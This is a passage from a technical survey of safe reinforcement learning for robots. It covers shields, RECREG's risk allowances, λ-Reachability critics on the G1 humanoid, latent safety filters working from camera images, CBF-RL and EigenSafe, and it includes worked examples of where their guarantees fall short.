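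In the tests with the two-wheeled car, the filtered learners matched or exceeded the final reward of the unfiltered ones. In one task, where the car had to circle quickly inside a square wall, the simulating filter also sped up learning, probably because the learner lost less time to collisions.

### Shields

The filters described so far work with continuous states. A *shield* applies a similar check to a finite model of the environment, and it can calculate the whole safe set in advance. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a delivery drone in a city. The engineer divides the city into cells and leaves out anything that doesn't affect safety, such as the temperature or the delivery address. The engineer then models wind and other aircraft as an opponent that always makes the worst possible move for the drone.

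The calculation first marks the collision states as dangerous. It then keeps marking states from which the opponent can force the drone into a dangerous state. When no more states can be marked, the unmarked states are the largest safe set of the model. The calculation takes time proportional to the size of the model. During flight, the shield blocks any action that could lead out of the safe set.

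A shield can allow every action that is safe in its model, whereas a backup policy usually rules some of them out, but the model has to be small enough to search. Könighofer and colleagues report that current methods can handle billions of states. With 100 cells per axis, a billion states covers four variables but not five. The guarantee also depends on the model's accuracy. A shield can keep the drone out of every state marked as a collision, but the drone can still crash if its vision system fails to recognise an obstacle.

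Some risks are impossible to rule out, so *probabilistic shields* allow any action after which the chance of failure can still be kept within a limit. However, repeated risks can add up to more than the limit. Suppose the limit is 10% over four steps, and at each step a drone can choose between an action that fails 10% of the time and one that never fails. The shield permits the risky action at every step because the drone could avoid all risk afterwards. A drone that takes the risky action all four times fails with a probability of 34%. Könighofer and colleagues accept this weakness because rules that track past risks are harder to compute and tend to be too restrictive.

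### RECREG and its convergence guarantee

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, October 2026) closes this loophole by giving each step its own risk allowance, with the allowances adding up to no more than the total permitted risk ε. The shield accepts an action only if the probability of ever failing, when a learned backup policy takes over after that action, is below the step's allowance. If the system runs forever, the allowances have to shrink quickly. In one of the paper's schedules, a total of 5% allows about 3% at the first step, 0.03% at the tenth and 0.0003% at the hundredth.

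RECREG has three modes. The first uses a known model, as an ordinary shield does. The second estimates the model by counting how often each action leads to each state. The third replaces the model with a critic, a table of estimated probabilities of failure within H steps for every state and action. RECREG computes this table backwards from step H, much as Lee and colleagues do with time slices, so the critic needs no discount factor.

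The convergence theorem covers all three modes. It states that, with probability 1, the learned task values converge to the best achievable under the shield's restrictions, and that the final controller's risk of ever failing is at most ε. For the critic mode, this requires:

- a finite number of states and actions, with a table entry for each
- infinitely many visits to every pair of state and action
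- learning steps that shrink at a suitable rate
- a fixed number of steps H within which any excessive risk becomes visible
- a backup policy whose risk from the starting states is already below ε.

This guarantee holds only in the limit of learning. Before then, the critic may accept dangerous actions for a finite but unknown time, and the theorem does not bound the number of failures during that time. The second condition also conflicts with the purpose of a shield. It requires trying every dangerous action infinitely often, and therefore failing infinitely often, but a working shield prevents those attempts.

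The mode that estimates a model has a guarantee after a finite amount of data, but the amount is large. The number of visits required to each state-action pair grows with (H/ε′)² times the number of states, where H is the horizon and ε′ is the tolerated error in the estimated risk. For 1,000 states, a horizon of 20 steps and an error of 0.01, this product is four billion, not counting a constant and a logarithmic factor.

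The bound on total risk also needs a correction, because its proof omits the risk that the backup policy takes before the shield first accepts an action. Suppose ε is 0.1, with an allowance of 0.05 for each of two steps. In the starting state every action fails with probability 0.09, which the theorem permits. That exceeds the step's allowance, so the backup policy takes over, with the same risk of failure. In the next state, the task policy proposes an action that fails with probability 0.049, and the shield accepts it. The total risk is 0.09 + 0.91 × 0.049, or about 0.135, which exceeds ε. The steps before the first acceptance can add at most ε, so the bound holds with 2ε in place of ε.

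Goodall and Belardinelli also disagree with Oh and colleagues about how the task policy should learn. Oh and colleagues treat the filter as part of the environment, so the learner credits the result to the action it proposed. Goodall and Belardinelli say this can fail while the filter still makes mistakes. If the filter once allowed a dangerous action that earned a high reward, the learner may continue to rank that action highest. RECREG therefore gives every rejected action a value of zero. The two positions are compatible, because the theorem of Oh and colleagues assumes a filter that is perfect from the start.

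In small grid worlds and a simplified Pacman, RECREG reached the required safety probability in almost all cases, and most of the exceptions had larger state spaces. A version with neural networks learned to play the Atari game Seaquest from screen images, using a learned model of the game. It rarely broke the safety rules and scored higher than the methods it was compared with. But it used a fixed allowance of 0.01 per step, which adds up to as much as 270 over episodes of up to 27,000 steps. The theorem requires a total below 1, so the result is purely empirical.

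### Learning the model with error bars

Research on learning a model safely predates most of this work. In *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017) trained a neural network to balance a simulated pendulum without it ever falling during learning. They estimated the unknown part of the dynamics with a *Gaussian process*, a statistical method that gives a prediction and an error bar for every state and action. The error bars are narrow near past measurements and wide elsewhere.

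Berkenkamp and colleagues proved safety using a *Lyapunov function* v, which is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else, like the height of a ball in a bowl. If v falls at every step taken from the region where v ≤ c, the system stays in that region and moves towards the goal. The safety margin is then c − v. Since the next state is uncertain, they required v to fall even at the unfavourable end of the error bar.

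Learning starts with a controller that works in a small region around the goal. The algorithm chooses an informative action inside the region, measures the result and updates the error bars. As the error bars narrow, it can prove a larger region safe and improve the controller there. With high probability the system never leaves the region, provided the error bars contain the true dynamics at every state. Unlike PS2-RL's theorem, this guarantee does not assume that the dynamics are known.

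It is also much harder to scale, because Berkenkamp and colleagues checked the condition at grid points and required an extra drop in v to cover the gaps between them.

Two years later, Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues replaced this grid check with planned paths in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* (2019). The controller predicts a path with error bars, and the path must end in a set already known to be safe. This resembles the idea behind backup policies, with uncertainty added. They tested the method on a pendulum and on a cart balancing a pole.

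Later work has not added many dimensions without weakening the guarantee. *Safety-Guided Deep Reinforcement Learning via Online Gaussian Process Estimation* (2019) includes a test on the half-cheetah, the running robot with 18 state variables, but the aim there was to minimise the number of catastrophes during training. *Computationally and Sample Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes how to adjust the error bars based on the accuracy of earlier predictions. In one test, the method started with a pendulum model whose mass and length were both 20% too high, and the lowest safety margin during training still averaged above zero. Other work focuses on the error bars themselves, including *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026).

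Oh and colleagues name the Gaussian process as one of the obstacles to handling larger systems. The time the standard calculation takes grows with the cube of the number of measurements, so ten times as much data takes about a thousand times as long.

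## Learned critics on humanoids and from camera images

Yun and colleagues tested their provably safe method on a drone with ten state variables. One version of the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, has 37 driven joints. Its state has 86 variables, counting an angle and a velocity for each joint and twelve numbers for the position, orientation and motion of the trunk. For a robot arm that has to lift an open bag of sweets, nobody can list all the state variables, because they would have to describe every sweet and every fold in the bag.

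Many researchers therefore train a critic anyway and measure how often it is wrong. Feng, Singh and colleagues (2026) argue for this approach on a humanoid in *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring*. A balancing controller can rescue the robot from many stumbles if it takes over early enough. A monitor that recognises most of these stumbles in time will prevent falls, even without a proof that it is correct. Waiting for a proof would leave the robot with no monitor, because hand-derived barrier functions scale poorly to whole-body balance and exact solvers for random systems handle only a few dimensions. Sampling is also awkward because a slight change to a joint angle can push a foot through the simulated floor and corrupt the data, so engineers have to reach new states by running the robot.

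How much to rely on such a monitor depends on its error rate, which can be much higher on the robot than in simulation.

### A look-ahead of random length

λ-Reachability, which Chen and colleagues published in June 2026, trains a safety value for one fixed controller. The value is the lowest margin the robot will meet if that controller keeps running. A negative value therefore means that this walking controller will fail, although another might still save the robot. The method produces a monitor and does not choose or correct actions.

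The usual one-step update learns from the critic's own estimate at the next state, so news of a fall travels back one step at a time and picks up the network's errors on the way. Waiting for the end of each run and taking the lowest recorded margin avoids this, but it needs complete runs and gives noisy targets. λ-Reachability mixes the two. For each recorded state, the algorithm does the following:

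1. It draws a number of steps n. After each step the look-ahead continues with probability λ, so its average length is 1/(1 − λ), or 100 steps for λ = 0.99.
2. It takes the lowest margin recorded over those n steps.
3. With probability δⁿ, it also includes the critic's estimate for the state where the look-ahead ended.
4. It moves the critic towards the resulting minimum.

With positive values meaning safe, the equation is:

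$$V(s_t) = \mathbb{E}\big[\min\{\, g(s_t),\ \dots,\ g(s_{t+n-1}),\ b \,\}\big]$$

Here b equals V(s_{t+n}) with probability δⁿ. Otherwise it is a number too large to affect the minimum.

Two critics can produce different targets only through b, so one update multiplies the largest gap between them by at most the average of δⁿ, which is δ(1 − λ)/(1 − λδ). With λ and δ both at 0.99, that factor is about 0.5, while the discounted equation with γ = 0.99 guarantees only 0.99. Guaranteeing a hundredfold reduction in the gap therefore takes seven updates instead of 459.

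In the discounted equation, γ controls both contraction and accuracy, whereas λ-Reachability uses separate parameters for the two. The update is a contraction for any δ below 1, and Chen and colleagues proved that the solution then approaches the true value as λ approaches 1. Raising λ also strengthens the contraction, because longer look-aheads depend less on the critic's own estimates.

The separation is complete only in that limit. For any λ below 1, the solution still errs towards "safe", because leaving out the critic's estimate amounts to assuming that nothing bad happens later. The size of the error depends on δ. If the margin drops from 1 to −0.1, the discounted critic with γ = 0.99 misses failures ten or more steps away. With λ = 0.99, λ-Reachability misses failures 50 or more steps away if δ is also 0.99, 18 or more if δ is 0.9, and 11 or more if δ is 0.5. The error also grew as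 δ fell in the experiments. On flat ground, the trained critic scored 0.21%, 7.76% and 17.54% of doomed states as safe for those three values of δ.

### Results on the G1

Chen and colleagues tested the method on a simulated G1 with 37 joints, which walked on flat ground, crossed slopes and stairs, or dodged thrown balls. The critic received 123 to 310 numbers per step, including a height map on the rough terrain. On flat ground, the robot failed if its trunk dropped to 0.2 metres or tilted more than 45 degrees. They also pushed a physical G1 with 29 joints or threw balls at it, and applied critics trained in simulation to the recorded data.

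The table compares λ-Reachability, at λ = 0.99, with the discounted critic of Fisac and colleagues. Warning time is how far ahead of a failure the critic warned, as a share of the longest possible warning. Margin error is the mean squared difference between the critic's output and the lowest margin recorded later in the run.

| Test | Warning time, λ | Warning time, discounted | Margin error, λ | Margin error, discounted | Doomed states scored safe, λ | Doomed states scored safe, discounted |
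|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, flat ground | 99.98% | 22.05% | 0.09 | 1.04 | 0.21% | 49.31% |
| Simulation, rough ground | 97.92% | 21.94% | 0.08 | 0.40 | 6.49% | 59.68% |
| Simulation, thrown balls | 99.40% | 22.61% | 0.13 | 0.18 | 6.12% | 60.47% |
| Real robot, flat ground | 80.91% | 62.07% | 0.19 | 0.44 | 20.31% | 45.21% |
| Real robot, thrown balls | 73.59% | 13.52% | 0.48 | 0.75 | 30.54% | 72.20% |

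The critic is unlikely to be flagging every state, although doing so would earn perfect scores on warning time and on doomed states, because its margin errors are low and its curves of overall classification accuracy approach those of a critic trained directly on the recorded outcomes.

The labels for which states are "doomed" come from simulated runs of at most 1,000 steps. If a run ends without a failure, the robot is labelled safe for ever, even if it would have toppled a moment later. Chen and colleagues call the labels "empirical estimates that can be biased". The figures therefore measure agreement with finite recordings, which is weaker than agreement with the true safe set.

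The simulated comparison may also disadvantage the baseline. Training took 2,000 steps, and each one-step target came from a slowly updated copy of the critic. By the listed settings, that copy could catch up with the critic only about ten times, so information about a fall could reach back roughly ten time steps. Longer training would probably narrow the gap, though slow learning is the problem λ-Reachability is meant to fix.

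The comparison is even less controlled on the real robot, because the λ critic trained with three extra loss terms that the baseline lacked, and its advantage there may come partly from those terms. It also missed far more doomed states than in simulation, about one in five on flat ground and three in ten with thrown balls. A shorter look-ahead, with λ = 0.5, did slightly better on flat ground, giving 84% of the possible warning. Chen and colleagues suggest that long look-aheads depend on a predictable future, which noisy joint sensors don't provide. Their theorems apply to the equations, and all their results for the trained network and the robot are empirical.

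The random pushes also determined which states were in the critic's training data. To fill the gaps, Feng and colleagues train a value function for the G1's balancing controller and a measure of how unfamiliar each state is. A second controller then disturbs the robot to reach unfamiliar states, avoiding those from which a fall already looks certain. They run the balancing controller from each new state, add the results to the training data, and repeat the process until few new states turn up. In use, the monitor switches to the balancing controller if recovery looks doubtful or the state is too unfamiliar.

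This monitor uses a three-second horizon, assuming that a robot able to recover will do so within that time. Feng and colleagues report that it transferred without retraining to a physical G1 with 29 joints. They describe its boundary as empirical, so its support comes from tests on the model and the robot.

They also point out a bias that appears when events are random. Combining recorded margins with an averaged estimate makes their recovery critic slightly too cautious, but it makes a critic that predicts the worst margin overestimate safety. Suppose the margin is 0.2 now and the worst margin afterwards is equally likely to be 1 or −0.6. Those two average 0.2, so a one-step target is also 0.2, but the worst margin, counting the current one, averages −0.2. Longer look-aheads reduce this error, which is another reason to use λ-Reachability on a robot that people push.

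### Critics that work from camera images

A humanoid's joint sensors measure most of its state, but a robot that must avoid spilling a bag of sweets has only camera images. Latent safety filters replace the missing state with a *latent*, a list of numbers that a neural network computes from each image. A second network predicts the next latent from the current one and an action. The two networks form a *world model*, a learned simulator in which engineers can train a critic without causing real spills.

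Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, labelled images by whether they showed a failure and trained a classifier on a world model's latents to serve as the safety margin. They then trained a critic inside the world model with the discounted equation. At run time, the filter predicts the latent one step ahead and switches to a learned safety policy if the critic's value for that latent is too low.

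They first checked the method on a simulated car with three state variables, where a grid gives the exact answer. Working from images, the critic classified as safe about 1% of the states where failure was unavoidable, compared with 5% for a critic that received the true state. Its safety policy kept the car safe from 240 of 250 difficult starting states, compared with 246 for the other critic's policy. The latent had 544 numbers even though the car's state has only three, so the length of a latent is a poor guide to the state dimension.

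In a simulated task where an arm must lift a block from between two others without toppling them, the filter cut failures from 36% to 20%. A critic of the kind Srinivasan and colleagues proposed, trained in the same world model, cut them only to 28%. Tightening its threshold cut failures to 22% but left 70% of tasks unfinished.

For the bag of sweets, the latent had 98,304 numbers, and the world model learned from 1,300 recorded runs on a real arm. Nakamura and colleagues deliberately used a controller that gripped the bag by the wrong end. It spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it, and three of those four runs spilled only one sweet. The filter also worked with bags of other colours and a different tablecloth. It failed with two stiffer kinds of bag, probably because the world model had never learned how such bags move.

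To catch such cases, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, trained several networks to predict the next latent state and treated strong disagreement between them as a failure to avoid. In a simulated block-pulling task with 1,000 starting positions, 20% of runs failed with their filter, UNISafe, compared with 30% with the earlier latent filter, but the share of unfinished runs rose from 1% to 8%. When the team used a real robot arm to replay 50 recorded action sequences that had brought down a Jenga tower, UNISafe also failed less often than the earlier filter.

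But several networks trained on the same data can agree and all be wrong. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) added a slippery patch that made a simulated car move one and a half times as fast as in training. The networks in UNISafe kept agreeing until the car crashed. Cao and Bansal instead compare each predicted latent with the one computed from the next image. Their filter takes the lowest safety value over a range of latents around the prediction, and the range widens as recent errors grow.

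They tested four filters in 480 runs on a real arm that had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When the camera images arrived late, the best of the other filters rescued half as many failing runs as theirs. UNISafe did have the lowest failure rate in some simulated tests with a mismatched world model, though it often stalled.

*CrossSafe* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, September 2026) examines whether one critic can protect several kinds of robot. It takes its latent from a frozen network pretrained to encode images and robot geometry, then adds features such as the speed of each link. With no learned world model, the critic trains on runs in an ordinary simulator. The tests covered five two-armed robots and five tasks, with an obstacle in the path of a planner that ignored it. Each critic trained on four of the robots and then also had to protect the fifth.

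| Filter and test | Failures without filter | Failures with filter | Task success without filter | Task success with filter | Runs with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nakamura and colleagues, simulated blocks | 36% | 20% | 64% | 80% | 50 |
| Nakamura and colleagues, real bag of sweets | 73% | 26% | – | – | 15 |
| Seo and colleagues, simulated blocks | 41% | 20% | 58% | 72% | 1,000 |
| Tabbara and colleagues, training robots | 64.1% | 39.8% | 32.2% | 23.7% | 5,000 |
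| Tabbara and colleagues, unfamiliar robots | 64.1% | 49.8% | 32.2% | 29.4% | 1,250 |

CrossSafe's gains are modest, and the robots it was trained on completed fewer tasks with the filter than without it. On one of the unfamiliar robots, the filter raised the collision rate from 51.6% to 56.0%. CrossSafe adds link features to the frozen network's latent, along with a weighting of the scene by its distance and direction from each link. On average, these additions did little to prevent collisions. Without them, the collision rate was 38.3% on training robots and 51.5% on unfamiliar ones, and the differences from the rates with them were smaller than the spread between the five trained critics.

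The discount factor may account for some of the collisions. Tabbara and colleagues used 0.9 with a threshold of zero. Suppose an arm starts 5 centimetres from the obstacle and moves 2 centimetres closer at each step. It cannot stop in time and ends up 1 centimetre inside the obstacle. With these settings, even the exact solution gives the starting state a positive score, which counts as safe. Speed is another barrier to using CrossSafe on hardware. The filter acts 25 times a second in simulation, which leaves 40 milliseconds per decision, but one decision took 73 milliseconds on the graphics card they used.

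### What a guarantee can cover when the state is learned

If training found the exact solution in the latent space, the robot would avoid failure only "in its representation of the world", as Nakamura and colleagues put it. A sweet that the camera cannot see is not in that representation. The discounted equation has one solution here too, but that result is only about the equation. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the world model, the failure classifier and the critic leave the working filter with no formal assurance. Tabbara and colleagues say the same of CrossSafe.

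*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) explains why a proof about the latent does not automatically carry over to the robot. The encoder may give a safe state and an unsafe one the same latent, for instance because it omits the position of an obstacle. A filter that reads only the latent and the action then cannot tell the two states apart, however well its critic is trained. A proof can allow for this with extra safety margins, but calculating them requires the true state, which the robot does not have.

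Their alternative is a statistical guarantee that holds for any latent, even a bad one. It uses *conformal calibration*, which sets the filter's threshold from dangerous actions held out of training. Suppose the critic gives each of 99 such actions a danger score. The filter accepts a new action only if its score is below the fifth-lowest of these. A new dangerous action drawn in the same way is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so the filter accepts it with probability at most 5%. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) describes a similar calibration for an arm that might spill a bottle.

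The guarantee depends mainly on the condition "drawn in the same way", which may fail for a new task or controller because either can lead to other kinds of dangerous proposals. The 5% applies to each dangerous proposal, not to a whole run. If a controller makes ten independent dangerous proposals, the chance that the filter accepts at least one could be as high as 40%. When the filter refuses an action, safety depends on a backup policy that works from every state the engineer counts as recoverable. If these conditions are met, the guarantee is at the model level when the calibration data come from a simulator, and at the machine level when they come from the robot itself.

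If a latent doesn't separate safe transitions from dangerous ones, the filter can needlessly refuse safe actions. To measure this mixing, Mootz and colleagues grouped similar latents and actions into cells and counted the safe transitions that shared a cell with a dangerous one. If a cell holds nine safe transitions and one dangerous one, a filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse all ten to refuse the dangerous one. They compared three ways of using safety labels in a simulated navigation task. A separate encoder trained only on those labels mixed safe and dangerous transitions the least, and its filter refused the fewest safe actions.

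Other latent filters come with conformal guarantees about something narrower than safety. Seo and colleagues calibrate how much disagreement counts as unfamiliar, and their theorem limits how often the filter flags a familiar situation by mistake, but not how often it misses a danger. Cao and Bansal's theorem limits how often the world model's error exceeds the range their filter searches. With the settings of their simulated arm, it allows this in up to 47% of the steps in a 100-step run, with 95% confidence, and one such step may be enough to knock over a vase. Both theorems are statistical statements about one network, and neither paper claims that the robot will stay safe.

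### Training with a filter and then removing it

Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, also worked with the G1, but wrote the safety margin by hand instead of learning a critic. They used a filter only during training so that the finished controller could run without one. They argued that noisy sensors and limited computing power make a run-time filter hard to use on a humanoid.

For obstacle avoidance, the margin h is the distance to the nearest obstacle, and the filter treats the robot as a point that can change its velocity instantly. As in the barrier filter of Yun and colleagues, the filter limits the speed of approach to a constant α times h. If the controller commands a faster approach, the filter slows it to that limit, and the controller's reward is reduced because a correction was needed.

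The theorem applies to this moving point with the filter switched on. If the margin starts at h₀ and each time step lasts Δt, the margin after k steps is at least (1 − αΔt)^k h₀ minus an error term. The error term becomes negligible as the steps get shorter, but for any real step length the bound permits a slight violation. The guarantee is for a model with two state variables and doesn't cover the humanoid's legs or the network that remains after the filter is removed.

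In 1,000 random two-dimensional courses, a controller trained with both the filter and the penalty reached its goal 99.0% of the time with the filter running and 92.7% without it. Training with the penalty alone gave 91.9%, which suggests that most of the caution came from the penalty. The training filter mattered more when random disturbances pushed the point about. Without a run-time filter, the combined method then succeeded in 91.7% of courses and the penalty alone in 87.6%. A controller trained with the filter but without the penalty fell from 98.8% to 38.7% when the filter was removed. Yun and colleagues saw a similar collapse when they removed the projection layer from their drone.

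On the physical G1, the trained controller moved 12 leg joints. The robot steered around obstacles even when its commands pointed straight at them, and it climbed stairs indoors and outdoors. On 30-centimetre steps, it caught its feet and stumbled with a controller trained without the safety terms, but went up and down with the CBF-RL controller. Yang, Werner and colleagues document these runs with photographs and plots but do not report the number of attempts.

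## What carries over from the pendulum, assumption by assumption

Nobody appears to have trained a binary critic on anything larger than a pendulum, such as a humanoid. But the theorem and the algorithm rest on a handful of assumptions, and we can partly predict whether the guarantees would survive on a larger machine by checking whether those assumptions would hold there.

The proof by Castellano and colleagues never uses the number of state variables. On a humanoid with 86 of them, any exact solution other than "everything is unsafe" therefore defines a control-invariant safe set, just as it does on the pendulum. The other conditions of the experiment matter more:

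| | Pendulum experiment | Walking humanoid | Does the theorem still hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| State variables | 2 | 86 | yes |
| Actions | 5 torques | any torque at each of 37 joints | yes |
| Known safe data | a grid of states near upright | recordings of a trusted controller | yes, the proof does not use them |
| True safe set | computed on a grid | unknown | yes, the proof does not use it |
| Disturbances | none | pushes, slips, model errors | only with a changed equation and known limits |
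| Measurements | exact | noisy | no |

The algorithm has more trouble than the theorem in almost every row.

### From the samples to every state

The algorithm checks the network against the equation only on stored transitions, so a single missing transition can hide a certain failure. The risk depends on how far a state can be from the nearest sample.

Suppose each of n variables ranges from 0 to 1, and the distance between two states is the largest difference in any one variable. Having a sample within 0.05 of every state then takes 10^n samples, as with the stored plans of Castellano, Pan and Mallada. A robot that records 50 transitions a second could collect the 100 samples for two variables in two seconds, but the ten billion for ten variables would take more than six years, even if no sample were wasted.

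The pendulum experiment stored up to 50,000 transitions, or 10,000 for each of the five torques if divided equally. If each state variable is scaled to run from 0 to 1, 10,000 samples can form a 100 by 100 grid, which puts every state within 0.005 of a sample in each variable. With ten variables, 10,000 samples are enough for only two per axis, and that distance rises to 0.25. With forty, even two per axis would take about a trillion samples. Straight-line distances are larger, because small differences in many variables add up. In ten dimensions, it takes at least four trillion samples to come within a straight-line distance of 0.05 of every state, wherever they are placed.

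The usual bridge from samples to all states is a *Lipschitz constant*, a number L such that moving the input by a distance ε changes the output by at most Lε. Mulagaleti and Del Prete (2025), in *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, use two of these constants to check a learned safety function B together with a fixed controller. One constant, L_f, limits how far apart two neighbouring states can be after one step. The other, L_B, limits how fast B changes. The check requires that from each sample, where B has the value b, the controller moves the system to a state where B is at least (1 − α)b + δ, with α between 0 and 1 and some slack δ. From a state at distance ε from the sample, the next value of B can be lower than that by at most L_B L_f ε. B therefore stays at zero or above if

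$$\varepsilon \le \frac{(1-\alpha)\,b + \delta}{L_B L_f}$$

With L_B = 1, L_f = 1.2, α = 0.5 and δ = 0.06, samples must lie within 0.05 of every state at the edge of the safe set, where b is zero. Where b is 0.5, a distance of 0.26 is enough. Mulagaleti and Del Prete therefore sample densely near the edge and sparsely inside. In high dimensions, though, little of the volume lies far from the edge, so sampling sparsely there saves little. The layer within 0.05 of the surface of a unit cube takes up 19% of its volume in two dimensions, 65% in ten and over 98% in forty. The number of samples in their bound still grows exponentially with the dimension.

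Requiring slack also rules out verifying the largest safe set. A toy car that brakes as late as it can keeps the same value V until it stops, so there is no slack at the edge of that set. The check can pass only on a smaller set, from whose edge the controller can push the system back inside.

Some functions have no Lipschitz constant. A binary critic jumps from 0 to 1, and a walking robot's velocities jump when a foot hits the floor. In *Certifiable Reachability Learning Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function*, Li, Lee and colleagues (2024) give a one-variable reach-avoid problem in which even the exact undiscounted value jumps. They multiply future margins by a discount factor γ, which preserves the margins' signs (El-Hajj and colleagues chose the same kind of discount in 2026), and prove that the resulting value has a Lipschitz constant if γL_f is below 1. For L_f = 1.2, this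 condition requires γ below 0.83, so a margin 25 steps away keeps less than 1% of its weight.

*Extracting Forward Invariant Sets from Neural Network-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) reports a successful Lipschitz-based check of a network with three inputs in 8.76 seconds. In a separate test on artificial networks with ten hidden neurons each, the computation required grew exponentially with the number of inputs. Random sampling does not avoid this growth. *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026) derives an error that shrinks as N^(−1/(d+2)) for N random samples and d state variables. Halving that error takes 16 times as many samples with two variables, 4,096 times as many with ten and about four trillion times as many with forty.

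Engineers can make fewer assumptions if they accept a weaker guarantee. *Data-Driven Certificate Synthesis* (2025) gives a probabilistic bound that needs no Lipschitz constants and does not depend on the dimension. The bound depends on how many of the sampled trajectories are needed to determine the certificate, and it leaves some chance that a new trajectory will fail.

Li, Lee and colleagues keep the certainty but can limit it to states near the current one. They tested their method on a race between two small drones, whose joint state has 12 variables, and they say computing the true set directly is infeasible in that case. During flight, the method can check whether every state in a small region around the current one reaches the target safely. One version of the check uses a Lipschitz bound, which loosens as the number of steps grows. With L_f = 1.2, a difference of 1 centimetre can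 grow to 38 centimetres in 20 steps. A second version uses second-order cone programming, an optimisation technique, instead of the Lipschitz bound.

### Continuous torques

The pendulum's motor had five settings, and a network with five outputs can score them all at once. Real motors accept any torque within their limits. The theorem still holds for this continuous range of actions. Its proof requires some action to have the value 0 whenever the lowest value is 0, which is true for any number of actions because only two values are possible.

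Each added joint multiplies the number of actions the algorithm has to choose from. With five torques per joint, 12 leg joints give about 244 million combinations, and all 37 joints of the G1 give about 7 × 10^25. No network can have an output for each combination, so the network has to take the action as an input, and the algorithm has to search for the best next action.

If the search misses the best action, the label comes out too high, so the critic may err on the side of caution and reject a safe action. Choosing from a coarse set of torques is also cautious, because a state that five torques can keep safe remains safe if the motor can also apply others. But relabelling spreads false alarms backwards just as it spreads real ones, and in a large system the false alarms could leave nothing marked safe.

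Continuous actions also enlarge the space that the samples must cover, because a filter will have to evaluate torques that lie between the recorded ones. For the G1, the coverage calculation therefore includes 123 variables, 86 for the state and 37 for the action.

### Safe data without an equilibrium

The known safe data for the pendulum came from a small grid of states around its balanced position. A robot in mid-stride has no such equilibrium and would often topple if it froze.

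The remaining option is to use recordings of a trusted controller. These share a problem with the labels of Chen and colleagues, because a robot that was still upright when the recording stopped may have fallen a moment later. Engineers can discard the last few seconds of each recording, assuming that a doomed robot would fall within that time. If a doomed state remains in the data, the algorithm will not correct its label, because it fixes the label of every known safe pair at 0.

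Even if the safe data are correct, they cover very little of a high-dimensional state space. A grid over the middle fifth of each variable's range takes up 4% of the space in two dimensions and about a ten-millionth in ten dimensions. The algorithm also omits the rule that would force an exact solution to extend beyond the data. How far the accepted region extends beyond the known safe data therefore depends on how the network happens to generalise.

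The closest evidence comes from a system with four state variables, which is still few enough to solve on a grid. *Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints* (2025) compares two ways of training critics on discounted and undiscounted safety equations. One adds a loss term that favours larger safe sets, and it generally found larger sets than training without the term. The discounted and undiscounted equations led to similar boundaries. This suggests that training on an undiscounted equation can work beyond two variables, and that an engineer can steer it away from solutions with smaller safe sets.

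### No true safe set to compare with

Castellano and colleagues used the pendulum's computed safe set both to check the result and to choose the starting states for training. On a humanoid, engineers have to start from states they only believe are safe, such as standing still. The robot then comes near the edge of the safe set only when something goes wrong.

Without the true set, it is also hard to notice when the critic rejects safe states. A fall exposes the opposite error, since a robot that starts in an accepted state and takes only accepted actions should not fall if the critic is right. But when the critic rejects a safe state, the filter steers the robot away and the failure count stays the same. A critic could exclude a humanoid from most of its largest safe set without adding a single failure. On the pendulum, a plot of the accepted states against the true set would show the missing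 region.

Rao and colleagues faced the same limit. They solved their joint equation exactly for a discretised double integrator, a point whose acceleration the controller chooses. For the larger simulated robots, where they describe exact computation as intractable, they measured rewards and safety costs instead.

### Random disturbances and EigenSafe

On a real floor, the same action from the same state can have different results, for example when a robot's foot lands on a loose tile. Engineers often model such disturbances with a bell-shaped distribution, which puts no upper limit on their size. Every control step then carries some chance of failure, however well the controller acts. If that chance is never below one in a million, a robot that takes 50 control steps a second has less than a 50% chance of running for four hours without failing. The probability is at most 1.3% for a full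 day and zero for an unlimited time.

A binary critic marks an action safe only if the system can avoid failure forever afterwards. If random falls are always possible, no action meets that standard, so the critic has to mark every action unsafe. That solution was useless on the pendulum, but here it is correct. The algorithm would probably drift towards it, because each random fall stays in the data and relabelling spreads its effect to earlier steps.

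Jang, Park and colleagues, in *EigenSafe*, a paper from the 2026 Robotics: Science and Systems conference, measure how quickly the chance of survival falls instead. Let Z(t, s) be the probability that a machine with a fixed controller has not failed after t steps, starting from state s. Failed states count as 0, and

$$Z(t+1,s) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,Z(t,s')\,]$$

where s′ is the random next state. Each step applies the same linear operation to the whole function Z. As when someone multiplies a vector by the same matrix over and over, one pattern comes to dominate:

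$$Z(t,s) \approx c\,\varphi(s)\,\rho^{\,t}$$

Each further step multiplies the chance of survival by the *eigenvalue* ρ. Because ρ is the same for every starting state, it measures the safety of the controller as a whole. The *eigenfunction* φ measures how safe the states are relative to one another, and c is a constant.

Take a robot that is either steady or unsteady. When steady, it stays so with probability 0.8 and otherwise becomes unsteady. When unsteady, it recovers with probability 0.3, stays unsteady with probability 0.3 and falls with probability 0.4. Here ρ is 0.9, and φ is 1 for the steady state and 0.5 for the unsteady one. This satisfies the equation in both states:

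- Steady: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9 × 1.
- Unsteady: 0.3 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.9 × 0.5.

The robot survives four steps with probability 0.75 if it starts steady and 0.38 if it starts unsteady. The probability of surviving 50 steps is below 0.01 in both cases, but it is still twice as high if the robot starts steady. A binary critic would give the two starting states the same label.

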